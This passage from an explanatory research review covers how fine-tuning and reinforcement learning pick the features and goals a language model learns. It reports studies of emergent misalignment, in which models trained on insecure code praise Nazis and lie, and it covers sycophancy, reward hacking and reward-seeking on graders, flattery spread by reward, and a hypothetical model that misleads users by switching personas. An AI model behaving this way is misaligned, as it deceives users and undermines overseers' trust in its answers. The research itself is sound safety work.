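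The measurements agreed with this, since a feature's strength for the probe closely followed the size of its activation difference, even for unusual features such as a planted random string. The probe rankings were almost identical in four other models (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), including one 19 times larger and models from two other developers. For probes, then, the pre-trained representations largely decide the outcome, and pre-training at different companies seems to produce much the same order of features.

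Fine-tuning fits this account less well. Feature strengths in fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the activation differences averaged over a passage. Planted marks were much stronger than their activation differences would predict. A likely reason is that a mark occurring once hardly changes the average over a long passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to the place where it occurs. The study proposes this explanation but could not confirm it.

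Measuring at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, works better. The rank correlation between fine-tuning strength and the activation difference at that token was 0.85. The ranking from fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with the rankings from fine-tuning four other models. So activations from before fine-tuning predicted the order of features about as well as the results of fine-tuning a different model did.

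This is the strongest evidence for the view, although it requires a more careful definition of extractability. Extractability has to mean how much a feature affects the model at the point where it answers, rather than whether the feature is present somewhere in the activations. Which of two features is easier to read off can also change from layer to layer. In probes at different depths, language was strong in the early layers and strongest near the end, but fell sharply in the middle. Whether a text argues for a thesis showed the opposite pattern.

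### Why safety-relevant features lose

Leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t") and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Most of these weak features are ones a developer would want a monitor to detect.

In one contest between tone and truth, the training data paired lies with emotional language and true statements with a flat tone. The fine-tuned model was then given a flat passage in which every sentence was false, including one about clockwork engines under the Atlantic that produce the tides. It classed this passage with the true statements, with log-odds of 5.6, and classed an emotional but accurate passage about bones with the lies, with log-odds of 10.4. The log-odds averaged 8.0 in favour of tone, so the model relied far more on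 tone than on truth to classify these two passages.

To check whether the lies in the original passages were too subtle, the study made the losing feature more extreme wherever it could, as in the passage about the tides. This moved fine-tuning towards that feature by 3.7 on average, enough to reverse 58% of the near-ties but not the decisive contests, which had margins of 10 to 30. It moved the probe by only 0.22 and reversed one of 663 contests.

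The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, did somewhat better, and all its safety-relevant features became stronger in fine-tuning. Harmful advice gained most, but lying and sycophancy still ranked near the bottom. The difference is in the same direction as the RoBERTa results, where more pre-training shifted preferences towards more abstract features. The comparison doesn't establish the cause, since the two Qwen models differ in much more than size.

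The study also added conflict cases to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. The number of these cases mattered, rather than their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues and Warstadt and colleagues both reported shares, but they kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results can't separate the two. The free-energy formula also suggests that the number should matter more, because each conflict case adds a fixed amount to the total misfit of the wrong rule.

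In a further experiment, the study included one whole conflict cell in training and tested the model on the other. For the code-or-prose classifier, this means training on Spanish prose labelled "prose" and testing on English code. The extra cell usually moved the margin 10 to 20 points towards the intended feature, and the model handled the remaining cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the spurious feature was more than about 12.7 points stronger, and most of these failures involved safety-relevant behaviours such as lying. A developer who collects only one kind of counterexample may therefore get a poor lie detector.

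### Naming the intended feature

A prompt can change the winner without any change to the passages or the pre-trained weights. The study repeated its fine-tuning with prompts that named one of the two features and described what X and Y meant. One such prompt asked the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they used and to ignore everything else. (Inoculation prompting also names a behaviour, but in order to suppress it.)

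Naming a feature in the prompt shifted fine-tuning towards that feature in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of a pair and a named feature. This usually held even when the named feature had been losing. Some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, did worse when the prompt named them. The author's explanation is that they were already so dominant that they had little to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for lying.

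Naming hardly affected the probe, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. The activations on the passage barely changed. So the prompt changes how the model reaches an answer but has little effect on how it represents the text.

This counts against any version of the view that predicts the outcome from the representation of the passage alone. A broader version is still possible, because the model's ability to follow the instruction also comes from pre-training. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) makes more direct use of that ability by training models to rely on or ignore whichever features the prompt names. It reports that this also works for features absent from training. But a prompt can only name features that the developer has thought of.

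### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

The difference between two features' strengths doesn't depend on how the training data combined them. Strengths should therefore predict the same winner for Spanish code against English prose as for English code against Spanish prose. Reversing the correlation gave similar results in most pairs, but there were clear exceptions. The winner changed between sycophancy and hedging, sycophancy and remarks in brackets, and argumentative structure and a planted string, as well as between mood and confidence.

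The calculation for the probe can't produce such a result. With the correlation reversed, the probe's direction becomes **a** − **b**, and the conflict cases lie at ±(**a** + **b**)/2. The dot product of the two is the same as before, even if **a** and **b** point in similar directions. This fits the finding that reversals occurred almost only in fine-tuning.

The reversals usually involved features with similar directions in the activations, but many such pairs showed no reversal, and the author found no rule that distinguished the pairs that reversed from those that didn't. Some reversals may be due to chance, since retraining on the same data sometimes changes which of two closely matched features wins. Another possible explanation is that certain combinations, such as confident and happy, form a familiar kind of text with its own representation, so the model would be choosing between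 more than two features. The study did not test this.

The study's author also thinks it more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong. Nobody reviewed the AI-written code in detail, and the generated passages, which are the author's biggest concern, were only spot-checked. For example, if Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to change its style when it writes false statements, a contest between lying and tone would not compare the two cleanly. Such an error could move individual features up or down the ranking, but it would be less likely to produce a consistent ranking across hundreds of pairs, or the agreement between fine-tuning and activations at the last token.

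### Shortcuts that nobody chose

In all these experiments, the researchers chose two features and built data in which the features coincided. Developers usually start with the data and don't know which features coincide in it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies a shortcut that can arise when each subject area has its own typical sentence patterns. A model may associate a grammatical pattern with a subject and answer according to the pattern instead of the meaning.

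They first showed that this can happen by building a dataset in which each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own sequence of parts of speech. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, to complete the sentences. The table shows the accuracy of the largest, with 13 billion parameters, when a fact appeared in its usual sequence and in that of another type of fact.

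| Change to the wording | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same grammar | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model had learned the facts but often failed to produce them in an unfamiliar grammatical pattern, and it gave the same answer when antonyms had changed the meaning of the sentence. The smaller models showed a similar drop for unchanged wording. But grammar alone was not enough, because accuracy was very low when random words filled the usual pattern. Grammar is the shortcut here, whereas Warstadt and colleagues treated it as the deeper feature a model should prefer. More pre-training could make this shortcut more likely if it makes grammar easier to use.

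Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same shortcut in FlanV2, an existing collection of instruction data that OLMo-2-7B had been trained on, in which each task has its own templates. On a sentiment classification task, the model's accuracy with synonyms was 0.85 in templates that counted as familiar and 0.48 in the others.

The method would itself produce some of this drop, which weakens the result. The researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. Accuracy in the familiar templates was also only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on grammar should score high in both cases, and low scores suggest that it relies on particular words. The evidence is fairly good that OLMo-2 learned some shortcut from the wording of FlanV2, but not that the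 shortcut was grammar. GPT-4o showed a similar drop, from 0.69 to 0.36, but the researchers call this result speculative because they don't know whether it was trained on the same data.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in an existing dataset, rather than choosing the features in advance. The dataset, MNLI, is a large collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They kept patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. For example, the word "never" was associated with the label "contradiction". To test whether a trained classifier relied on a pattern, they edited the pattern out of a sentence pair while preserving the meaning, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

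BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both were fine-tuned on the same data. BERT used patterns associated with contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa. The two models have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in their pre-training, so this is evidence from naturally occurring shortcuts that pre-training affects which ones a model adopts. Ravuru and Srivastava did not measure how extractable each pattern was in the two models, which would show whether extractability could have predicted the difference.

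## The view that the model infers who would have written the data

Pre-training text has many authors and characters, and a model predicts it better if it can tell what kind of person is writing. Some researchers think models use the same ability when they learn from fine-tuning data. On this view, training on an answer makes the model behave more like whoever would have given that answer. A model trained on insecure code may therefore acquire other habits of someone who supplies insecure code without a warning.

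*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this theory and credits the general idea to many earlier writers. A persona is a kind of character or author that a language model can imitate. It may derive from real people, fictional characters or AI systems in the training text. According to the theory, pre-training teaches a model a wide range of personas, and later training changes how strongly the model favours each one. The later training uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, so it shapes the model's picture of the Assistant. On this view, people can predict how a chatbot will behave by asking what its Assistant would do.

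The theory makes no clear prediction about the code-or-prose classifier, because almost any author would give Spanish code the same label. It is more useful when a model writes whole answers, which reveal more about their author.

### Updating on training examples

Marks and colleagues describe the shift in weight as Bayesian updating. If a training example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, then

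P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

A persona gains weight if it was more likely than the others to give that answer to that prompt. The theory comes without numbers, but a small invented example shows how it works. Suppose there are only two possible authors, one malicious and one ordinary, and the malicious one has a prior probability of 2%. If each training answer is 1.5 times as likely to come from the malicious author, then after n independent examples

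odds of malicious author = (0.02/0.98) × 1.5ⁿ

| Training examples | Odds of malicious author | Probability of malicious author | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 13% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 54% | 22% |
| 20 | 67.9 | 98.5% | 39% |

The prior matters much less than the ratio of 1.5. Making the prior ten times smaller delays the process by only about six examples. If the user had asked for insecure code, an ordinary author would supply it too, so the ratio would be close to 1. At exactly 1, the probability of a malicious author stays at 2% no matter how many examples follow.

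### Why traits arrive together

The last column of the table concerns behaviour that never occurs in the training data. Its probability is an average over the personas:

P(behaviour) = Σ P(behaviour | persona) × P(persona | training data)

The figures assume that the malicious author answers unrelated questions harmfully 40% of the time and the ordinary author 0.1% of the time. After twenty examples of insecure code, the model gives harmful answers to 39% of unrelated questions, although none of the examples contained such an answer. The model therefore learns a set of traits together. Which traits go together depends on the pre-training text, where someone who sabotages code is also more likely to wish people harm.

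The traits that a model infers about the author need not be moral ones. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained on archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. An author from the late nineteenth century would use those names and give that number of states.

This theory is compatible with the views about simplicity and pre-trained representations. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas because a persona already supplied by pre-training is a simple way to fit the dialogues, and because they think deep learning favours reusing existing mechanisms. The prior over personas then acts as the inductive bias.

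### Insecure code and its educational control

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original datasets and repeat some of the experiments. The main dataset had 6,000 requests for help with Python. The Assistant answered each one with insecure code that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. After fine-tuning on these replies, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Two control datasets helped to identify the cause.

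| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's reply | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same tasks | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The educational control is the best evidence for the persona view. Its replies are identical to those in the insecure dataset, so a theory based only on the features of the replies would predict the same result for both. The persona view predicts different results, because giving insecure code to a teacher who asks for it is not a sign of malice.

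However, the educational framing confined the misalignment in GPT-4.1 to similar contexts without preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset seven times, and the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when they added a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

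The broader result doesn't depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct advice did not. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when it rewarded bad advice. A reward conveys much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had a representation of general misalignment that training could draw on.

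### Economics answers with a political slant

The persona view also predicts broad changes from data that contain nothing harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tested this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) with 200 questions about economics. Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each, in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked these models about other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored the political lean of each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

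Averaged over topics outside economics, the score fell by 0.186 after training on right-leaning answers and rose by 0.168 after training on left-leaning ones. Three other judge models gave almost the same pattern. The models' accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original, so the training had not damaged them in general. The shifts were smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, at −0.04 and +0.09.

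Some details suggest that the models learned particular characters and not just a position on the left-right spectrum. One model, trained on answers from a snobbish admirer of classical music, expressed right-wing opinions about transgender people but left-wing ones about the environment. On a poster about the study, Graham and colleagues write that the models seem to adopt specific personas, though they don't claim to know the mechanism.

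Another result fits the persona view badly. The researchers asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose "right", "clockwise" or a similar option 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics did so about 54% of the time, and those trained on left-leaning economics about 41%. Conservatives are not known to prefer these physical directions. Graham and colleagues suggest that the shift came from a shallow association between words, and such associations might also contribute to the other shifts.

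They also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This usually moved its opinions in the same direction as fine-tuning, but much less. Updating would predict this difference, since five examples are weaker evidence than 200. In the invented example, five training examples raise the probability of the malicious author only to 13%. But the same five examples produced most of the fine-tuning shift on new economics questions and little of it elsewhere, which is harder to explain. If the examples worked only by changing the model's estimate of the author, one would expect the shifts on economics and on other topics to grow together.

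### Personas inside the network

If fine-tuning selects personas that the model already has, researchers should be able to find them in its activations. Wang and colleagues looked for them in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million directions, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

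*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions formed for four traits within the first 0.22% of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model. They remained largely effective for steering the finished chatbot.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the search to four open models. To score misalignment, they sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions and counted those that a judge model rated harmful but coherent. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single direction raised the rate to 62% without any harmful fine-tuning.

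The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful directions. Many were about villains or domination. Fine-tuning on these texts, presented as replies to suitable requests, did not make the models coherently misaligned. A language model then wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, and training on those did cause misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, 10.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% under the same settings when the starting documents were random.

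This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that an Assistant that replies with a villain's words will look like a villain. Perhaps the human-written texts still read as web pages, and so revealed little about the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues could not determine whether the structure of the answers or their machine-written style made the difference.

### Who decides which personas count

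The persona view offers a good explanation of emergent misalignment after the fact. Forecasting it would require a list of possible personas, their prior probabilities, and the probability that each would have produced the training data. Marks and colleagues provide none of these, and the forecast can depend heavily on which personas are listed.

Suppose the worked example also includes a careless author, who has a prior probability of 10% and writes insecure code just as often as the malicious one. The examples don't change the ratio between these two probabilities, so the careless author stays five times as probable. After twenty examples, the probability of a malicious author is about 17%, compared with 98.5% when the list had only two authors. A model that has inferred carelessness should make more mistakes, but it shouldn't start praising Nazis. Marks and colleagues mention malice, sabotage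 and sarcasm as possible explanations for insecure code. Someone who didn't already know the result of the experiment might well have thought carelessness the most likely explanation.

The pre-trained model could supply some of the missing numbers. A researcher could describe each candidate author in a prompt and measure the probability the model then assigns to the training answers. The ratio of these probabilities for two authors would replace the invented 1.5, and the researcher could record the resulting forecast before fine-tuning. The researcher would still have to choose the candidate authors, but the fine-tuning results could then contradict the theory.

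Treating fine-tuning as literal Bayesian updating also overstates how much models change. Vetter and colleagues used 5,400 examples for each field. Even if each example were only 1.01 times as likely under a malicious author, the formula would make that author practically certain, yet at least 65% of the models' answers were not misaligned. This may be partly because a malicious character might answer many questions normally, but the examples are also far from independent, and gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues themselves think equating fine-tuning with updating is somewhat too strong.

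*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a persona appears outside the training domain is often a linear function of its rate inside, once both percentages are converted to positions on a bell curve. For an unsafe persona, the slope of that line was steeper when fine-tuning changed only early layers of the network than when it changed only later ones. An account based purely on what the data imply about their author can't explain this difference, because the examples are the same evidence whichever layers change.

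### One persona or many

Another difficulty is that a model can be misaligned in some contexts and well behaved in others. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asked for the answer in a Python template, the rate was 25%. For GPT-4.1, the same prompt raised the rate from at most 2.1% to 43%.

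If the model had a single estimate of the Assistant's character, the malicious persona should have dominated in every context. The theory allows the Assistant's persona to vary with context, so it is consistent with the result, but this makes the theory less informative unless something determines which contexts share a persona.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training in a context close to the default should therefore have broad effects, and training in a distant context should have narrow ones.

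They tested this by training two small models on four behaviours, including flattery and a habit of mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their default. This distance correlated with how narrowly the behaviour later spread (r = 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). One of the prompts asked for a playful character, and they also trained a model to respond to it as it would by default. Flattery learned under that prompt then spread much more widely. The gap between its rate under the training prompt and under other prompts fell from 26 percentage points to 6.

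An intervention confirmed these predictions. But the distance measures how similar two contexts are for the model in general, and calling it a distance between personas is an interpretation. Any theory in which the effects of training spread to similar contexts would make much the same predictions.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. In their experiments, fine-tuned models gave harmful answers more often when a question was closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. When they instead prompted models to act as an evil character, the frequency of harmful answers had no consistent relationship with this distance.

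The same content also caused about half as much misalignment when it appeared as code instead of advice. Li and colleagues then extracted a direction for misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised the second model's rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset selects the same evil persona. There could still be several personas that depend on the context and the data, but a theory with enough personas could fit almost any result.

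### Lost safety training as a rival explanation

Harmful fine-tuning may cause emergent misalignment by undoing part of the training that teaches chatbots to be helpful and avoid harm, without involving a malicious persona. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, defends this explanation by comparing three versions of a Qwen coding model: the pre-trained model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that instruction-trained version after further training on insecure code. Giordani measured the probability that each version assigned to a reply expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans. The instruction-trained version assigned it a low probability. The other two assigned it a much higher one and resembled each other closely, as if training on insecure code had moved the model back towards its pre-trained state.

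Giordani also compared the gradients from the insecure and educational datasets. Although the code was identical, the two sets tended to push the parameters in unrelated or opposite directions. This shows that the user's request affects what the model learns, which is consistent with both explanations.

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to, because probabilities add up to 100% and any probability that the helpful Assistant loses has to go to other personas. If fine-tuning only erodes earlier training, that probability should return to the general mixture of personas from pre-training, whatever the new data contain, but if the model infers an author, it should go to personas that fit the new data.

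Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment does not require the loss of that training. However, this version had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, and it may have lost some of that training. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the misalignment either. When Vetter and colleagues trained on good advice from the same fields, at most 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even though, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, benign fine-tuning can also weaken safety training.

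The economics experiments contain evidence for both explanations. Right-leaning and left-leaning data moved opinions in opposite directions, which the persona view predicts but erosion alone does not. Graham and colleagues also used leading questions to test how readily the models would express extreme views, and scored each answer from 0 to 1.

| Model | Extremity on hard-right questions | Extremity on hard-left questions |
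|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both models became more extreme on both sets of questions, and the right-leaning one scored slightly higher on the hard-left set. A conservative economist would hardly be more open to violent revolution, so a general loss of restraint better explains that part of the result. Most plausibly, the training data influence which opinions the model adopts, and weaker safety training lets it express more extreme ones.

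A cleaner test would be to ask the pre-trained model the standard questions in the same dialogue format and count its harmful answers. Erosion alone should not make a fine-tuned model more harmful than the pre-trained one. If a fine-tuned model were more harmful, in a way that matched its training data, erosion would not be enough to explain the difference.

### Behaviour outside any persona

Even a complete description of the Assistant might not be enough to predict a chatbot's behaviour, because some of that behaviour may come from outside any persona. Marks and colleagues leave open how much does. At one extreme of the possibilities they discuss, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant only as a mask. At the other, the network runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own.

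An intermediate possibility is that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with one persona, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and another, Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the chatbot misleads its users, but a search for dishonest personas would find none, because Bob is honest and the model doesn't use Alice to answer those questions.

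One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences affecting text that the Assistant does not write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. When the model continued the user's message, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pre-trained model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. So later training had done more than teach the model what the Assistant would say. It may have given the network preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles which explanation is right.

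In *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that they will remain so. Developers are making the training after pre-training longer and more intensive, which gives models more opportunity to learn goals that no character in the text had.

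## Which goals reinforcement learning selects

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, so the features that coincide with reward depend on the model's current behaviour, which changes during training. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a developer supplies the answers and can check in advance which features coincide in them.

A model can't learn from an answer it never tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the range of a model's attempts likewise limits which motives the reward function can act on. Two motives that lead to the same attempt also earn the same reward. A theory of reinforcement learning therefore has to explain which traits become more common, and which goal a model ends up with when several would have earned the same reward.

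### How a trait spreads

An attempt is everything the model writes in response to a prompt, including its reasoning. Its advantage A is its reward minus the average reward of the model's current attempts. Consider an idealised policy that keeps a separate score for every possible attempt and chooses each with a probability p proportional to e^score. If training raises each score at a rate equal to the attempt's advantage, then

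dp/dt = p × A

Now let z be 1 for attempts that show a certain trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's rate r is the sum of p × z over all attempts, so it changes at the rate

dr/dt = Σ pAz = Cov(z, A)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The average advantage is always zero, so the product of the averages is zero. A trait therefore becomes more common if it tends to occur in attempts that receive above-average reward.

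For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance with advantage equals r, the fraction of attempts that have the trait, times the mean advantage of those attempts. If 10% of attempts have the trait and their mean advantage is 0.5, r grows by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per unit of training time. A training step of 0.01 units would raise r from 10% to 10.05%.

The other 90% of attempts must then have a mean advantage of −0.056, so attempts with the trait earn 0.556 more reward than attempts without it. If this gap G stays the same, the rule becomes

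dr/dt = r(1 − r)G

and the log-odds of the trait rise at the constant rate G. The trait's rate follows the same S-shaped curve as learning in a deep linear network. The table uses the same gap of 0.556 for different starting rates.

| Starting rate | Initial growth per unit of time | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 0.0055 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.00056 | 12.4 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

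Biologists use a similar rule, the Price equation, for traits in a population. *Fruit of Preterition* derives it as

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wΔz]/w̄

where w is an individual's fitness, w̄ is the average fitness and Δz is the difference between offspring and parent. The first term describes selection and the second describes changes in transmission. The equation usually describes numerical traits such as height, but Mann, in *The Price Equation Since Price*, extends it to categories such as colour. The covariance rule for the idealised policy contains only selection. A real model can also get better at a strategy, or find a new one. *PRICE-RL*, a training method for designing biological sequences, separates these effects explicitly: one part of each update reweights sequences that the policy already produces, and the other moves it towards new ones.

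*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught language models to use different strategies from their pre-training data for different problems, and that choosing the right strategy sometimes contributed more than improving it.

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even when the trait doesn't contribute to reward. Suppose a model checks its code in half of its attempts at a task, and only those attempts succeed, for a reward of 1. It also flatters the user in 30% of the attempts where it checks and 10% of those where it doesn't. Flattering attempts then succeed 75% of the time, compared with 50% for all attempts. The rate of flattery, which starts at 20%, therefore initially grows by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per unit of time, and it reaches 30% once the model always checks its code. Flattery is a spurious feature here, correlated with reward only because the model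 already tended to flatter more when it checked its code.

### Common strategies and shared parameters

In the idealised policy, the probabilities of two strategies that earn the same reward stay in the same ratio throughout training. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't have this property. It updates on the attempts the model makes, so it updates common strategies more often, and a strategy's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose strategies A and B always succeed and everything else fails. The table shows the mix of A and B once the model succeeds 99% of the time.

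| | At the start | Idealised rule | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 20% | 66% | 92.5% |
| Strategy B | 10% | 33% | 6.5% |
| Everything else | 70% | 1% | 1% |

The AI safety group Geodesic illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics with a toy model in which A starts out twice as common as B and ends up 14 times as common, although the reward never favours A. Geodesic argues for studying the properties that a model already has when intensive reinforcement learning begins, because they can affect the result.

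A neural network also has no separate score for each attempt. All its attempts depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one attempt more likely changes the others too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give the size of this effect for a small update. Let U be the gradient of an attempt's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more likely most quickly. After an update on attempt j with learning rate η,

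change in ln p(i) ≈ η × A(j) × K(i, j), where K(i, j) = U(i) · U(j)

With a learning rate of 0.01, an advantage of 0.5 and a K of 20, attempt i becomes about 11% more likely. A negative K would make it less likely. The rule for a trait then becomes an average over pairs of attempts:

dr/dt = average of z(i) × K(i, j) × A(j)

So rewarding one attempt can spread a trait found in another, merely because the two have similar gradients. The attempts can be at different tasks, which is how training on one task can change behaviour on another.

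Huang and colleagues measured K for pairs of correct solutions that a Qwen model wrote to mathematics problems. K was much higher for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where it was close to zero or negative. Rewarding one solution therefore mostly promotes others that use the same method. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, several common training algorithms concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on a single strategy. In their experiments, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, which they attribute to the loss of alternative strategies.

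The formula makes K measurable, but only with the current model's gradients, and K changes as the model trains. Forecasting a long training run would also require predicting those changes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring what drives such changes in real training. It quantifies the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers want to know which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause. They also hope that measurements will provide a common basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. They report verifying the framework empirically across several training pipelines and models.

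### Going right or getting the coin

The best-known case of an agent learning the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to run and jump through levels, rewarding it for reaching a coin at the far right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, so it had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

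During training, "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same actions and so to the same reward. They had the same covariance with advantage, so selection by reward alone could not separate them. Going right may have been easier to learn, because the direction was the same in every level while the coin took up only a small part of the picture. This explanation depends on the availability of the two features, which the covariance rule leaves out. Brown and Young had to measure something similar separately for their maze agents.

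"Go right" describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but the agent need not have represented it as a goal. Unlike that agent, a language model could have the goal of getting a high score from its grader. Its pre-training text discusses reward functions, tests and graders, so it may learn to reason about its own grader. A model with this goal would also behave as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

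Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives, including reward-seeking, that training would favour about equally. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can change the training so that a model with good motives gets nearly as much reward.

### Do models aim for reward?

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, two ideas that people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A model seeks reward without hacking it if it sees that it could cheat on a coding test, concludes that the grader would notice, and solves the task properly. A game-playing agent that has no concept of reward may hack its reward without seeking it.

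Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believe about their graders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is

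log-odds of comprehensions in the first copy − log-odds of comprehensions in the second

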